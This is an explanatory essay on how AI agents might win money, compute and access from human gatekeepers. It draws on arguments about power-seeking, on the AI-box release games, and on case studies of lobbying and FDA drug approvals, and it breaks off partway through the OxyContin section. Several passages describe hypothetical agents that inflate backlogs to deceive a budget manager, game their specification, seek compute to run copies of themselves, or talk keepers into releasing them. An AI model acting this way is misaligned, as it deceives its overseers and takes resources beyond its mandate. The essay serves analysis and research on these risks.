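# Persuading human gatekeepers: how AI agents might gain money, compute and access

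## Gatekeepers, and why an AI system might need to persuade them

A gatekeeper is a person or body whose approval someone needs before getting money, computing power, access to a system or a favourable rule. Loan officers, drug regulators, grant reviewers and the people who administer a company's accounts are all gatekeepers, and applicants have long tried to win them over, both honestly and dishonestly. AI systems are now applicants too. They write emails, fill in forms and in some cases hold payment accounts, which raises the question of how much a capable system could obtain through persuasion.

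Suppose a firm runs its overnight data analysis with an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. The agent tells an engineering manager that the jobs are finishing late and asks her to raise the monthly cloud budget from $2,000 to $10,000. The manager is the gatekeeper. The resource is compute, meaning the chips, and time on them, needed to train and run AI systems. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent (or a lobbyist) acts. If the finance department must also agree, and has its own figures and its own reasons for keeping costs down, it forms a second gate. The firm will also have some rule, perhaps unwritten, about the burden of proof, meaning who must prove their case. If that burden is on the applicant, a gatekeeper who is in doubt should refuse.

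The agent has four ways to get the manager's approval. It can argue honestly, by sending the logs and showing that the workload has doubled. It can deceive her, by inflating the backlog or not mentioning a cheaper setting that would clear it. It can offer her something in exchange, such as moving her own project to the front of the queue; people offer each other favours, money and jobs. Or it can do some of her work, by drafting the cost review she would otherwise have to write, so that she only has to sign it. When the applicant's own staff or tools do part of the gatekeeper's checking, this is called a delegated review.

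Honest argument and deception are both persuasion, because they work by changing what the manager believes. An exchange can succeed without changing her beliefs, because it changes what she gains by saying yes. A ready-made cost review changes who judges the request. These categories overlap in practice, since a review that the applicant drafted also contains the applicant's arguments. Lobbying, the direct attempt to influence officials' decisions through argument, information, contacts or help, usually combines several of these methods, so a lobbyist's success is poor evidence for the power of argument alone.

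### Why an AI system would want more resources

An agent that is behind on a job has an obvious reason to ask for compute. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources, whatever their goals. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs compute to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms the subgoal of getting more of both. Where others hold the resources, Omohundro expects such a system to get them by trade or manipulation, both of which can involve persuading a gatekeeper, or by theft, domination or murder.

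The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) quotes his claim that some things raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

All this assumes an agent that weighs its actions by how well they serve its goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives an economic argument for expecting such an agent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles, and a shrewd opponent can take their money at each step. A system able to improve itself would want to remove such faults. In the limit it would maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible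 results, weighted by their probabilities, it values most. Christian Tarsney (2025) bases his proofs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* on the same assumption, but he calls it substantive and doubts that the threat of sure losses forces every highly optimised agent to maximise expected utility.

Trained systems need not behave like ideal goal-pursuers. Training rewards a language model for many kinds of behaviour, and nothing guarantees that this produces a single overriding goal that everything else serves. Thorstad mentions this doubt but focuses on another, which applies even to agents that do have goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The claim that an agent will pursue resources goes further than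 the claim that they would be useful to it, and the claim that it will pursue them however much this harms others is much stronger still. As an illustration, he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

An AI's answer to a hypothetical question in a chat is weak evidence of how it would act halfway through a long task with its budget running out. The bank robbery argument is stronger, though it weakens the case here less than it weakens predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad grants that most people sometimes pursue money, and says that he very much hopes to receive his monthly pay. Requesting a larger cloud budget is more like wanting a salary than robbing a bank. An agent could make that request because more compute would help with its task,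 without being ruthless. Thorstad's objection does cast doubt on whether an agent would go from asking to lying, which depends on the scruples that training has left in place.

Mathematical versions of the resource argument have not closed the gap. Thorstad examines the best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In their model an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and the power of a state $s$ is

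$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ is the most the agent can achieve starting from $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for already being in $s$, $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get, and the average is over the rewards the agent might have. If an agent values being switched off above everything else, most ways of shuffling its values among the states put the top value somewhere else, because being off is a single state and staying on leads to many. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be the best policy, where "tends" means that it holds for most shuffles of an agent's values.

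Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled. He also adds a large closed region of harmless states to the model, called Dreamland, where agents can only count sheep. The same theorem then implies that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay. Either this is right and the danger is easy to remove, or it is absurd and counting states is a bad guide to how agents behave.

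J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly selected desires bias a rational agent only towards certain kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals. He concludes that it has some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is far more than a cloud budget provides. Almost any agent would benefit from free compute, but asking for it uses up some of the manager's goodwill and gives her a reason to look at the logs. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on what the agent is trying to do.

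### Whose aim the request serves

Somebody gave Omohundro's chess robot its goal, and the trouble came from how the robot pursued it. So an AI system can seek resources improperly without having any aims of its own, and it helps to distinguish three situations.

In the simplest case, the agent asks for resources because the user or firm it serves wants it to. Any dishonesty is then the principal's. If the principal means harm, this is misuse, which Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe as harm that comes from human intent while the system may work exactly as designed. An agent can also overreach while doing its assigned task. For example, an agent told to finish an analysis by eight might exaggerate the backlog to the manager who approves compute, so that it can finish the work, although nobody at the firm wanted the manager misled. Grey and Segerie use the term "specification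 gaming" for meeting the letter of an instruction while violating its intention. Finally, an agent might have aims of its own and want the compute for something no principal assigned, such as running more copies of itself.

The manager reads the same email in all three situations, and checking the backlog is equally useful in each, but her remedies differ. If the principal was dishonest, she can hold them to account, and if the task was badly specified, she can rewrite it. Neither remedy helps much against an agent that hides its aims. Anyone judging a real case, such as the July 2026 incident between an AI agent and a software maintainer, first has to ask whose aim the agent was serving.

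### Influence and regulatory capture

When the gatekeeper is a public regulator and the same applicants keep winning, people speak of regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator has come to serve those it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. His general conclusion, quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), was that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His method was to study a regulation's effects in practice and infer from them what its makers had wanted.

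Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the work that followed. It moves from Stigler's approach to three-tier models, in which a legislature depends on an agency that knows more about the firm than the legislature does. The firm gains if it can induce the agency to withhold what it knows. The review covers channels such as revolving doors (officials who move to jobs in the industry, and back), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. According to *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's broad sense of regulation includes every form of state intervention in the economy, so it would be as reasonable to look for capture in a tax law or an export licence as in an electricity tariff.

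The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that observers are far too quick to find regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they criticise the use of an 1892 letter that scholars have long quoted as evidence of it. In the letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission it had set up would grow more inclined with age to see things as business and the railroads did. The letter shows that one interested observer predicted capture, but not that capture took place. Carpenter and Moss are equally critical of inferring capture from who benefits. When large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standards they already met, the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers.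 Inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or broad public support could each explain the stability of such rules just as well.

Their own definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is stricter. Regulation must be consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. A single approval doesn't meet the definition, even if the applicant obtained it by lying.

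This standard will miss some real capture, since firms seldom write down their intentions as Olney did. It is still the right one for judging whether persuasion worked, because an applicant who got what it wanted may have argued well, paid, or simply asked for something the gatekeeper already favoured. Scholars of capture have known for decades that their evidence is weak. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite Richard Posner's 1974 complaint that empirical research on the subject had not been systematic.

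### The AI-box games

A regulator or a budget holder can check a claim, wait a week or ask a colleague, but in two contests that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, staged in 2002, the gatekeeper could do little except refuse. People had repeatedly proposed holding a powerful AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky's reply each time was that an AI far more intelligent than a human would talk its keepers into releasing it. When his opponents said that no words could persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself.

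The two players met in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky, who played the AI, agreed to pay the gatekeeper if he had not been released by the end. He offered $10 to Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 to David McFadzean in July. Both men released him, so he paid nothing.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules that isolate persuasion quite strictly. The AI player may promise anything inside the story but may not offer real payments or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. One gatekeeper has sole power to decide and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the week passes immediately in the story, and if they test a cancer cure the AI has offered, the AI player decides the result. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. Neither player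 may reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought anyone who read a transcript would conclude that they themselves would not have fallen for it.

The later record is less impressive. Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. In 2013 a player called Tuxedage, who had already lost once, won as the AI under altered rules that forbade the gatekeeper to multitask or to type "k" after every message. Tuxedage nonetheless wrote in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception was a statistical anomaly. The second win in the title was a game he played as gatekeeper. He then played two more paid games to find out whether he had been skilful or lucky, and lost both. Other volunteers have reported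 wins for both sides, including a gatekeeper's defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and an AI player's defeat in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*.

These games support very few conclusions. The few wins show that someone who has firmly resolved to refuse can still give in. They don't show how often people give in, because nobody knows how many games went unreported, and the players were volunteers from a small community that took the danger of AI unusually seriously. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing. Without transcripts, no outsider can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, to emotional pressure, or to a wish to help make a point about AI risk. The persuader was also human, and a release had no consequences beyond the forfeit. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly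 anecdotal evidence". Controlled evidence on machines came much later, from randomised experiments such as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

After Tuxedage's win, readers asked the gatekeeper who had released him whether the decision still seemed right. After some thought, the gatekeeper said no and described it as more like a phase. A manager who similarly regrets raising a cloud budget can cut it again next month, but a payment that has left the account, or a password that someone has already used, is harder to take back.

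The rules also stop the gatekeeper from taking time to consult other people, which is the most common defence. One commenter on the frustrated AI player's report said he would respond to a real AI by sleeping on it and running the idea past some other smart people. Yudkowsky listed variants in which the AI must persuade a whole committee, or in which members can report its private approaches to one another, but he said he lacked the time to try them and left them to anyone who wanted to.

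## The 2004 US tax holiday: what firms gained by lobbying

Unlike the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games, the US Congress can take its time and have economists check what lobbyists tell it. In 2004 it nonetheless gave multinational companies a large tax cut they had lobbied for. The companies had to publish how much they used the tax cut, so researchers could compare the gain from a law with the money spent on getting it, which is rarely possible. Their best-known result is that companies saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

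### What the firms asked for

In 2004, the United States taxed its companies on their worldwide profits, but it collected the tax on most foreign profits only when a company brought them home, or "repatriated" them. *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, 2009) gives the example of a firm that earns $100 in a country where it pays $20 in tax. The American rate was 35%, so the firm owes the United States another $15 when it repatriates the profit. Many firms put off this tax by leaving their profits abroad.

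The American Jobs Creation Act, which became law in October 2004, let firms exempt 85% of these profits for one year. This cut the top rate from 35% to 5.25%, and the firm in the example would owe $2.25 instead of $15. To get the exemption, a firm had to bring the profits home in cash, and its chief executive and board had to approve a plan for spending them in the United States on permitted purposes, such as hiring, research or new plant. Dividends, share buybacks and executive pay did not qualify.

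*Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how the holiday became law. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Hewlett Packard, Intel and Eli Lilly, formed the Homeland Investment Act Coalition to ask for it, and a group representing over thirty more supported them. They had an opening because the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal. In March 2004 the European Union began charging a 5% tariff on some American goods, and it planned to raise the tariff by one percentage point each month. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and lobbyists competed to suggest uses for the money. Exporters with little profit abroad asked instead for a tax break on domestic manufacturing, and Congress granted both requests.

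Supporters in Congress said that the holiday would create more than 500,000 jobs in two years, and some firms said publicly that they would spend the money on investment, research and paying down debt. The holiday also looked cheap, because the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expected it to raise $2.8 billion in the first year and lose $3.3 billion over ten. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists did not work for the firms lobbying for the holiday, had concluded that it "would not produce any substantial economic benefits", but Congress went ahead anyway.

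### From $220 a dollar to $32

Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, collected the published accounts of 476 companies that had used the holiday to bring home $298 billion. They identified 93 that had lobbied for the lower rate. These 93 repatriated $208 billion, saved an estimated $62.5 billion in tax and spent $282.7 million on lobbying, which gives

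$$\frac{\$62{,}500\text{ million}}{\$282.7\text{ million}} \approx 221$$

The University of Kansas, where all three worked, announced this as a return of 22,000%. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), Mazza called the estimate conservative because the spending figure covered all of the firms' tax lobbying during the period. He added that nobody knew whether such a return was normal, since the gains from lobbying are seldom measurable.

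The $220 is an average return, the total gain divided by the total spent on lobbying. It measures what the lobbying earned only if the law would certainly have failed without the 93 firms' money. The other 383 companies in the sample brought home $90 billion at the same low rate, and the researchers found no evidence that they had lobbied for it. A firm deciding whether to join the campaign would want to know the marginal return, which is how much more tax it would save by spending one more dollar. When a law applies to every firm, the marginal return can be close to zero even if the average is very high.

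Another difficulty is that the $62.5 billion may be too high. It is about 30% of the money the 93 firms brought home, almost exactly the gap between the 35% and 5.25% tax rates, so it makes little allowance for the credit they would have received for tax paid abroad. The figure also rests on the assumption that, without the holiday, the firms would have brought home the same profits and paid the full rate. Most of that money would probably have stayed abroad, where the United States was collecting no tax on it.

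Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the marginal return on lobbying. They took 511 politically active firms with operations abroad and asked whether those that increased their lobbying most between 2001–02 and 2003–04 went on to repatriate more. A firm with a lot of cash overseas has good reason both to lobby for a holiday and to use it, so lobbying and repatriation would rise together even if the lobbying achieved nothing. The researchers therefore controlled for variables such as cash flow and tax rates. They also used an instrument, a factor that affects how much a firm lobbies but has no other connection with how much it repatriates. Their instrument was the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the firm had given the most money in 2001–02. They reasoned that a firm whose closest ally was conservative would need to spend less to win support for a tax cut.

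For the median firm, which had assets of about $5.1 billion, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax saved, or about $32 for each dollar. Much of the drop from $220 comes from the assumed tax saving per repatriated dollar rather than from the instrument. Chen and colleagues assume that the median firm had already paid 25.59% in tax abroad, so each dollar it repatriated saved it 8 cents (85% of the remaining 9.41%). Alexander and colleagues' totals imply a saving of 30 cents, at which the $32 estimate would be about $120.

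The $32 estimate is also shaky because its instrument predicts increases in lobbying poorly. Chen and colleagues cite a minimum score of 8.94 on the usual test of an instrument's strength, and theirs scores 2.79. When they use each firm's total lobbying instead, the score rises to 39.59 and the estimated saving falls to $7.21 million for $1 million spent. This lower estimate deserves more trust, though their summary reports the $32. They call the $32 an upper bound because it leaves out whatever firms had spent on the issue in earlier years.

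A more basic problem, which no instrument of this kind can fix, is that comparing firms misses any effect lobbying had on whether the law passed. If an extra million dollars of lobbying by one firm made the law more likely to pass, its competitors benefited too. The regression can show that firms that lobbied more also used the holiday more, but not how much less likely the holiday would have been without their lobbying.

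### Where the money went

Firms repatriated about $299 billion in 2005, compared with an average of $62 billion a year over the previous five years. To find out what they did with the money, Dharmapala and colleagues used confidential government surveys of multinationals. They compared firms that had the most to gain from the holiday with firms that had less to gain. Those with the most to gain paid little tax abroad and had subsidiaries in tax havens or holding companies. These features were already in place in 2004, so they could not have resulted from a firm's plans for the cash. The two groups had repatriated similar amounts before 2005. That year, average repatriations rose from $23.4 million to $122 million among the firms with the most to gain, and from $17.2 million to $31.9 million among the rest.

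The extra money did not increase investment, employment or research in the United States. Each additional dollar repatriated was associated with 79 cents more in share buybacks and 15 cents more in dividends. No increase in investment or jobs was found even among the firms that had lobbied for the holiday.

Congress had excluded buybacks and dividends from the permitted uses of the money, but Dharmapala and colleagues do not conclude that firms broke the law. A company could use repatriated cash to pay for a factory it had already planned, then give its shareholders the money it had set aside for the factory. A condition on how someone spends money does little when they have other money. A manager who raises an agent's cloud budget for one named job has the same problem if the agent can move its existing allowance to something else.

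Their survey data stop at the end of 2005, which is early for judging a promise about two years of hiring. Evidence from later years is cruder. The fifteen companies that repatriated the most money cut 20,931 American jobs between 2004 and 2007, according to a Senate subcommittee's count cited in a campaigners' report, which Tax Notes reproduced in *Advocacy Groups Criticize Lobbying for Repatriation Tax Holiday* (2011). The cuts appear to contradict the promise, but the count doesn't show whether some of those firms would have cut more jobs without the holiday. The campaigners also say that the money went to chief executives as well as shareholders, but Dharmapala and colleagues looked for a link between repatriation and executive pay and found none.

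### The campaigns that failed

Researchers studied the 2004 holiday because it passed and left good records. A failed lobbying campaign produces no tax savings to divide by its cost, so most measurable returns come from campaigns that succeeded.

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, designed a sample to avoid this. They drew organisations from the federal lobbying registers, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from famous ones to the payment of social workers in nursing facilities. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten of them after two years, and on six in ten after four. One failure, described by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2007) in *Does Money Buy Power*, was the attempt to abolish a 3% federal tax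 on telephone services. The proposal seemed to have everything in its favour, as the telecommunications companies hated the tax and abolition would have saved consumers money.

Even with failures on this scale, the average return could be high. If every campaign cost as much as the one in 2004 and had as much to win, and four in ten succeeded, the average return would be $88 per dollar spent, though most campaigns have far less to win. The larger error in the $220 figure comes from attributing the whole value of the law to lobbying, as if the firms' money had been the only reason it passed.

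Money on its own seems to decide little. In the 98 issues, the side with more lobbyists, members and donations was only slightly more likely to get its way, and the link was too weak to be statistically significant. One reason is that well-funded groups often fight each other. On 17 issues, organisations from *Fortune*'s list of the 25 most powerful lobbies opposed each other. The weak link does not prove that spending is useless, because groups spend more when they expect a hard fight. Many lobbyists also work to prevent change, so they succeed when nothing happens. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, drew a different lesson from the results, which was that a 40% success rate is very good in a city where it is so hard to get anything done.

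In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, the economist Karam Kang (2015) traced 538 energy policies through the bills of the 2007–08 Congress, including the many that died in committee. Only 45 became law. She then modelled the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable industries as four players, each choosing how much to spend for or against a policy based on what the others might do. On average, all their lobbying together changed a policy's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points. Lobbying was still profitable because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to an industry, so even that small a change was worth about $250,000. Kang estimates average returns of 137% to 152%, or roughly $1.40 to $1.50 of expected profit on each dollar spent.

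Opponents got much more for their money than supporters did. An industry that spent $3 million with nobody on the other side could lower a policy's chances by up to 1.2 percentage points, but could raise them by no more than 0.05. Kang notes that this asymmetry depends on the form of her model and may vanish under another. She also takes the list of policies as given, so she does not measure any influence lobbyists had over which policies Congress considered. Getting a holiday onto that list may have been most of what the multinationals achieved in 2004, since Congress was going to spend the $50 billion on something.

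Other studies reach conflicting results on whether lobbying benefits those who pay for it. *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) examines share prices around January 2006, when the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians and all lobbyists came under scrutiny. Firms lost about $1.2 million in value for each additional $100,000 they had spent on lobbying over the previous three years, which suggests that investors had considered the lobbying valuable. *Is lobbying valuable* finds that lobbying was associated with lower firm value from 1998 to 2015. *The Returns to Lobbying* examines American local governments and finds no overall link between hiring lobbyists and winning federal earmarks, which are funds Congress sets aside for particular local projects.

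Kang's result is the most useful of these for judging AI agents. It shows that persuasion can be worth paying for even when it almost never changes the outcome, provided the prize is large compared with the cost of asking. An agent that can write a thousand applications for a few dollars needs only a very low success rate to make a profit, so a gatekeeper who received a large number of applications could infer very little from that number about how persuasive any of them was.

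### The attempt at a repeat

Firms that had used the holiday lobbied for another in the 2009 stimulus bill and failed. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition, WIN America, to ask for much the same terms. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that by October, 73 members of Congress from both parties had signed up as co-sponsors, and that the coalition and its member firms had spent millions of dollars and employed dozens of lobbyists.

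This time, the promise of jobs could be judged against the results of the first holiday. Treasury & Risk's *Tax Holiday Backers Point to Big Picture* (2011) reports that advocates who faced questions about that holiday began to stress indirect benefits instead. The tax lobbyist Kenneth Kies said he would rather have the companies' foreign earnings in America than in France, whether they spent them on hiring or on buybacks. The American Action Forum (2011), a think tank, argued more broadly that taxing repatriated profits discouraged investment in the United States. Opponents cited the 22,000% figure as the reason companies were lobbying so hard.

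The Joint Committee on Taxation also now expected a repeat to lose $79 billion over ten years, 24 times its estimate for the original. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Tax Holiday for Overseas Corporate Profits Would Increase Deficits* attributes much of the difference to what firms had learned to expect. In 2004 Congress had written that it did not intend to enact the measure again. If it repeated the holiday anyway, companies would expect more of them, move more profits abroad and wait for the next one. Some seemed to be doing so already. The paper cites a study by the law professor Thomas Brennan, who found that a large group of multinationals added to their permanent overseas earnings about three times as fast in the three years after the holiday as before it.

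WIN America stopped lobbying in March 2012. Chen and colleagues report that it had spent $760,000 and realised there was little political will for a tax holiday that year. Citizens for Tax Justice, which opposed the holiday, said the campaign had once seemed unstoppable.

The cost estimate probably did more than the record on jobs to stop the 2011 bill. Congress passed the first holiday in 2004 despite hearing that it would do little for the economy. By 2011 Congress no longer had a $50 billion saving to spend, and a special committee was looking for ways to reduce the deficit. The Center for Public Integrity gave the cost as one reason the bill's prospects were mixed. But the jobs record and the cost are hard to separate, because firms' response to the first holiday was part of the reason the estimate was so high. Applicants' past conduct can count against them when they return to the same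 gatekeeper.

The companies could still leave their profits abroad. By September 2017, at least 322 of the 500 largest American companies held $2.6 trillion in foreign profits that they had not brought home, according to ITEP's *Trump's Plan Gives Corporate Tax Lobbyists Nearly Everything They Want* (2017). The Trump administration's tax plan proposed a low one-time rate on this money, reportedly around 10%. It also proposed, as the FACT Coalition's *Repatriation* complained, to stop taxing future foreign profits altogether, rather than suspend the tax on repatriation for a year. Congress passed a tax overhaul along these general lines in December.

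Anyone who followed the issue for four years from 2011, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with the issues they studied, would have recorded a defeat for the companies. Two years later, the companies had a lower tax rate on their old profits and a better system for new ones. Their lobbying may have contributed to this, after a delay. But part of the gain came from holding $2.6 trillion where the Treasury could not tax it, which gave them bargaining power even if nobody found their arguments convincing.

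## Three drug applications at the FDA: thalidomide, OxyContin and aducanumab

A multinational that failed to win a second tax holiday could leave its profits abroad and wait, but a drug company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). William S. Merrell applied in 1960 to sell the sleeping pill thalidomide and failed. Purdue Pharma won approval for the painkiller OxyContin in 1995, and Biogen won it for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021. All three applications had serious gaps in their evidence. Persistence does not explain who succeeded, because Merrell pestered its reviewer for more than a year.

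### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Merrell submitted its application for thalidomide on 12 September 1960, according to the historian Warsh (2018). The German drug had sold widely in Europe since about 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency six weeks earlier. She recalled in an FDA oral history that her supervisors gave it to her because thalidomide was a sleeping pill, and sleeping pills were easy to review.

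Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the agency did not object within sixty days. Staff sent a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, and Kelsey had heard that a drug had once gone through by default because somebody forgot. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she could deny the application only by proving the drug unsafe, which she had no data to do. But she could declare the application incomplete if she listed what was missing, and the sixty days restarted when the company resubmitted. She sent the first such letter on 10 November, just inside the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* describes requests for more information as the agency's usual way of extending the deadline.

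Merrell was supposed to show that thalidomide was safe, but if the reviewers were slow or distracted, it could sell the drug without having done so. An expense system that approves any request nobody answers within two days would give an AI agent the same advantage.

Kelsey and her colleagues could check only what was on paper, but that was enough to see that the company's claims went further than its evidence. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, thought the animal results looked good but asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals that absorbed little of it could take large doses without harm. Kelsey read some thirty doctors' reports and found most of them closer to testimonials than to studies. Any one of the three could hold up the application.

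Kelsey found the first sign of harm outside Merrell's application. Early in 1961, she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for long periods and developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet that was possibly irreversible. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter at about the same time but did not mention it in several phone calls. He went to Europe to investigate and came back suggesting that poor diet might be to blame. In May, Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell apparently knew of the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly, and he thought her letter slightly libellous.

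The neuritis led her to ask about pregnancy. If taking the drug for a few months could damage an adult's nerves, taking it for nine might harm a fetus. Merrell had only one study of pregnant women, all of them late in pregnancy. It offered to put a warning on the label but was unwilling to run another study.

UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes an FDA historian who says that companies could lobby the agency in those days, but that Merrell "took it up a notch". Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* recounts that Murray kept calling, writing and visiting, and that the company complained to Kelsey's superiors. He told her that Merrell wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Merrell's better argument was that people could kill themselves with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, but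 hardly with thalidomide. Kelsey thought this was partly true, but not enough to outweigh what nobody yet knew about the drug. In September 1961 the company brought in doctors who had tested thalidomide for it. They criticised the FDA until somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and they realised that nobody had the data.

On 30 November Murray phoned to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey admits she was very surprised. Her objections had been theoretical, and she had not been thinking of missing arms or legs in particular. She could hold out because she only had to point to a question that Merrell had not answered. If she had needed to prove a specific danger, she would have lost the argument months earlier.

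Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, but it had already sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. Its representatives told these doctors that approval was close, and the company told many of them not to bother much with records. The FDA had believed that thirty or forty doctors had the drug, and it got the full list only in April. The agency linked ten malformed children to these supplies and at least seven more to thalidomide obtained abroad. The rules required approval for sales but left experimental supplies almost unchecked, so Merrell could distribute the drug widely without persuading Kelsey.

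Only the FDA had to approve the drug. Kelsey's colleagues there also had the power to object, and Warsh notes that Daniel Carpenter, who has written on regulatory capture, stresses their part in the decision, though popular accounts tend to show her facing the drug company alone. Kelsey also called it a team effort, but said that the three reviewers, who worked in separate divisions, were "not much of a team".

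### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill, partly to lower prices, but had too little support. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, the thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass a heavily revised version in October 1962, without most of the measures on prices. Asterisk explains that Carpenter rejects the common view that disasters are the main source of American drug law. The law's contents partly support him, since its best-known rule, that drugs must be shown to work, does not address the harm thalidomide did.

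The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended the rule that a drug was approved if the government did not object in time. The government now had 180 days to either approve a drug or offer the company a hearing on the application. Companies had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug would have the effect they claimed. The law defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, so testimonials were no longer enough. The government could also require reports of animal tests before a company gave a drug to people, and doctors running trials had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and get their consent, with some exceptions.

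The law also limits the agency's power to refuse a drug. It lists the grounds for refusal, which include missing safety tests, too little information and a misleading label. If none applies, the agency must approve the drug, so a reviewer with doubts must be able to connect them to one of these grounds.

### OxyContin: one sentence on a label

When Purdue applied to sell OxyContin, a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly, it had to prove that the drug worked. Purdue Pharma (2019) defends the approval by citing 24 studies with more than 700 patients, including six well-controlled clinical trials, when two are usually enough. Fourteen of the 24 studies measured how the body handled the drug.

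None of this showed how easily people would abuse the tablets. Yet the label the FDA approved in December 1995 stated that delayed absorption, as OxyContin provided it, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". According to The Rural Blog (2018), which summarises a reporter's findings from court files, Purdue had done no research on the drug's potential for addiction. The tablets were easy to crush, and crushing them released the whole dose at once. In 1993, an FDA toxicologist had called for tests of crushed tablets, but Purdue had declined.

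The reviewers could have checked the claim without a large trial by insisting on the tests their own toxicologist wanted, or they could have removed the sentence until Purdue had run them. They evidently knew about crushing. According to a later FDA memo, the same label warned that broken, chewed or crushed tablets could rapidly release a potentially toxic amount of the drug. Anyone who read both passages could have worked out that a person seeking a high would crush the tablet first.

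Purdue had to prove that OxyContin relieved pain, but in practice nobody had to prove the sentence about abuse. The wording contributed to this, since a claim that something "is believed" is true if anybody believes it. Dr Reder, a Purdue witness, made a similar point in sworn testimony published by Marketplace (2017). He said that the sentence did not promise an effect but was a general statement based on the "rate hypothesis", the idea that drugs are less attractive to abusers when they act slowly.

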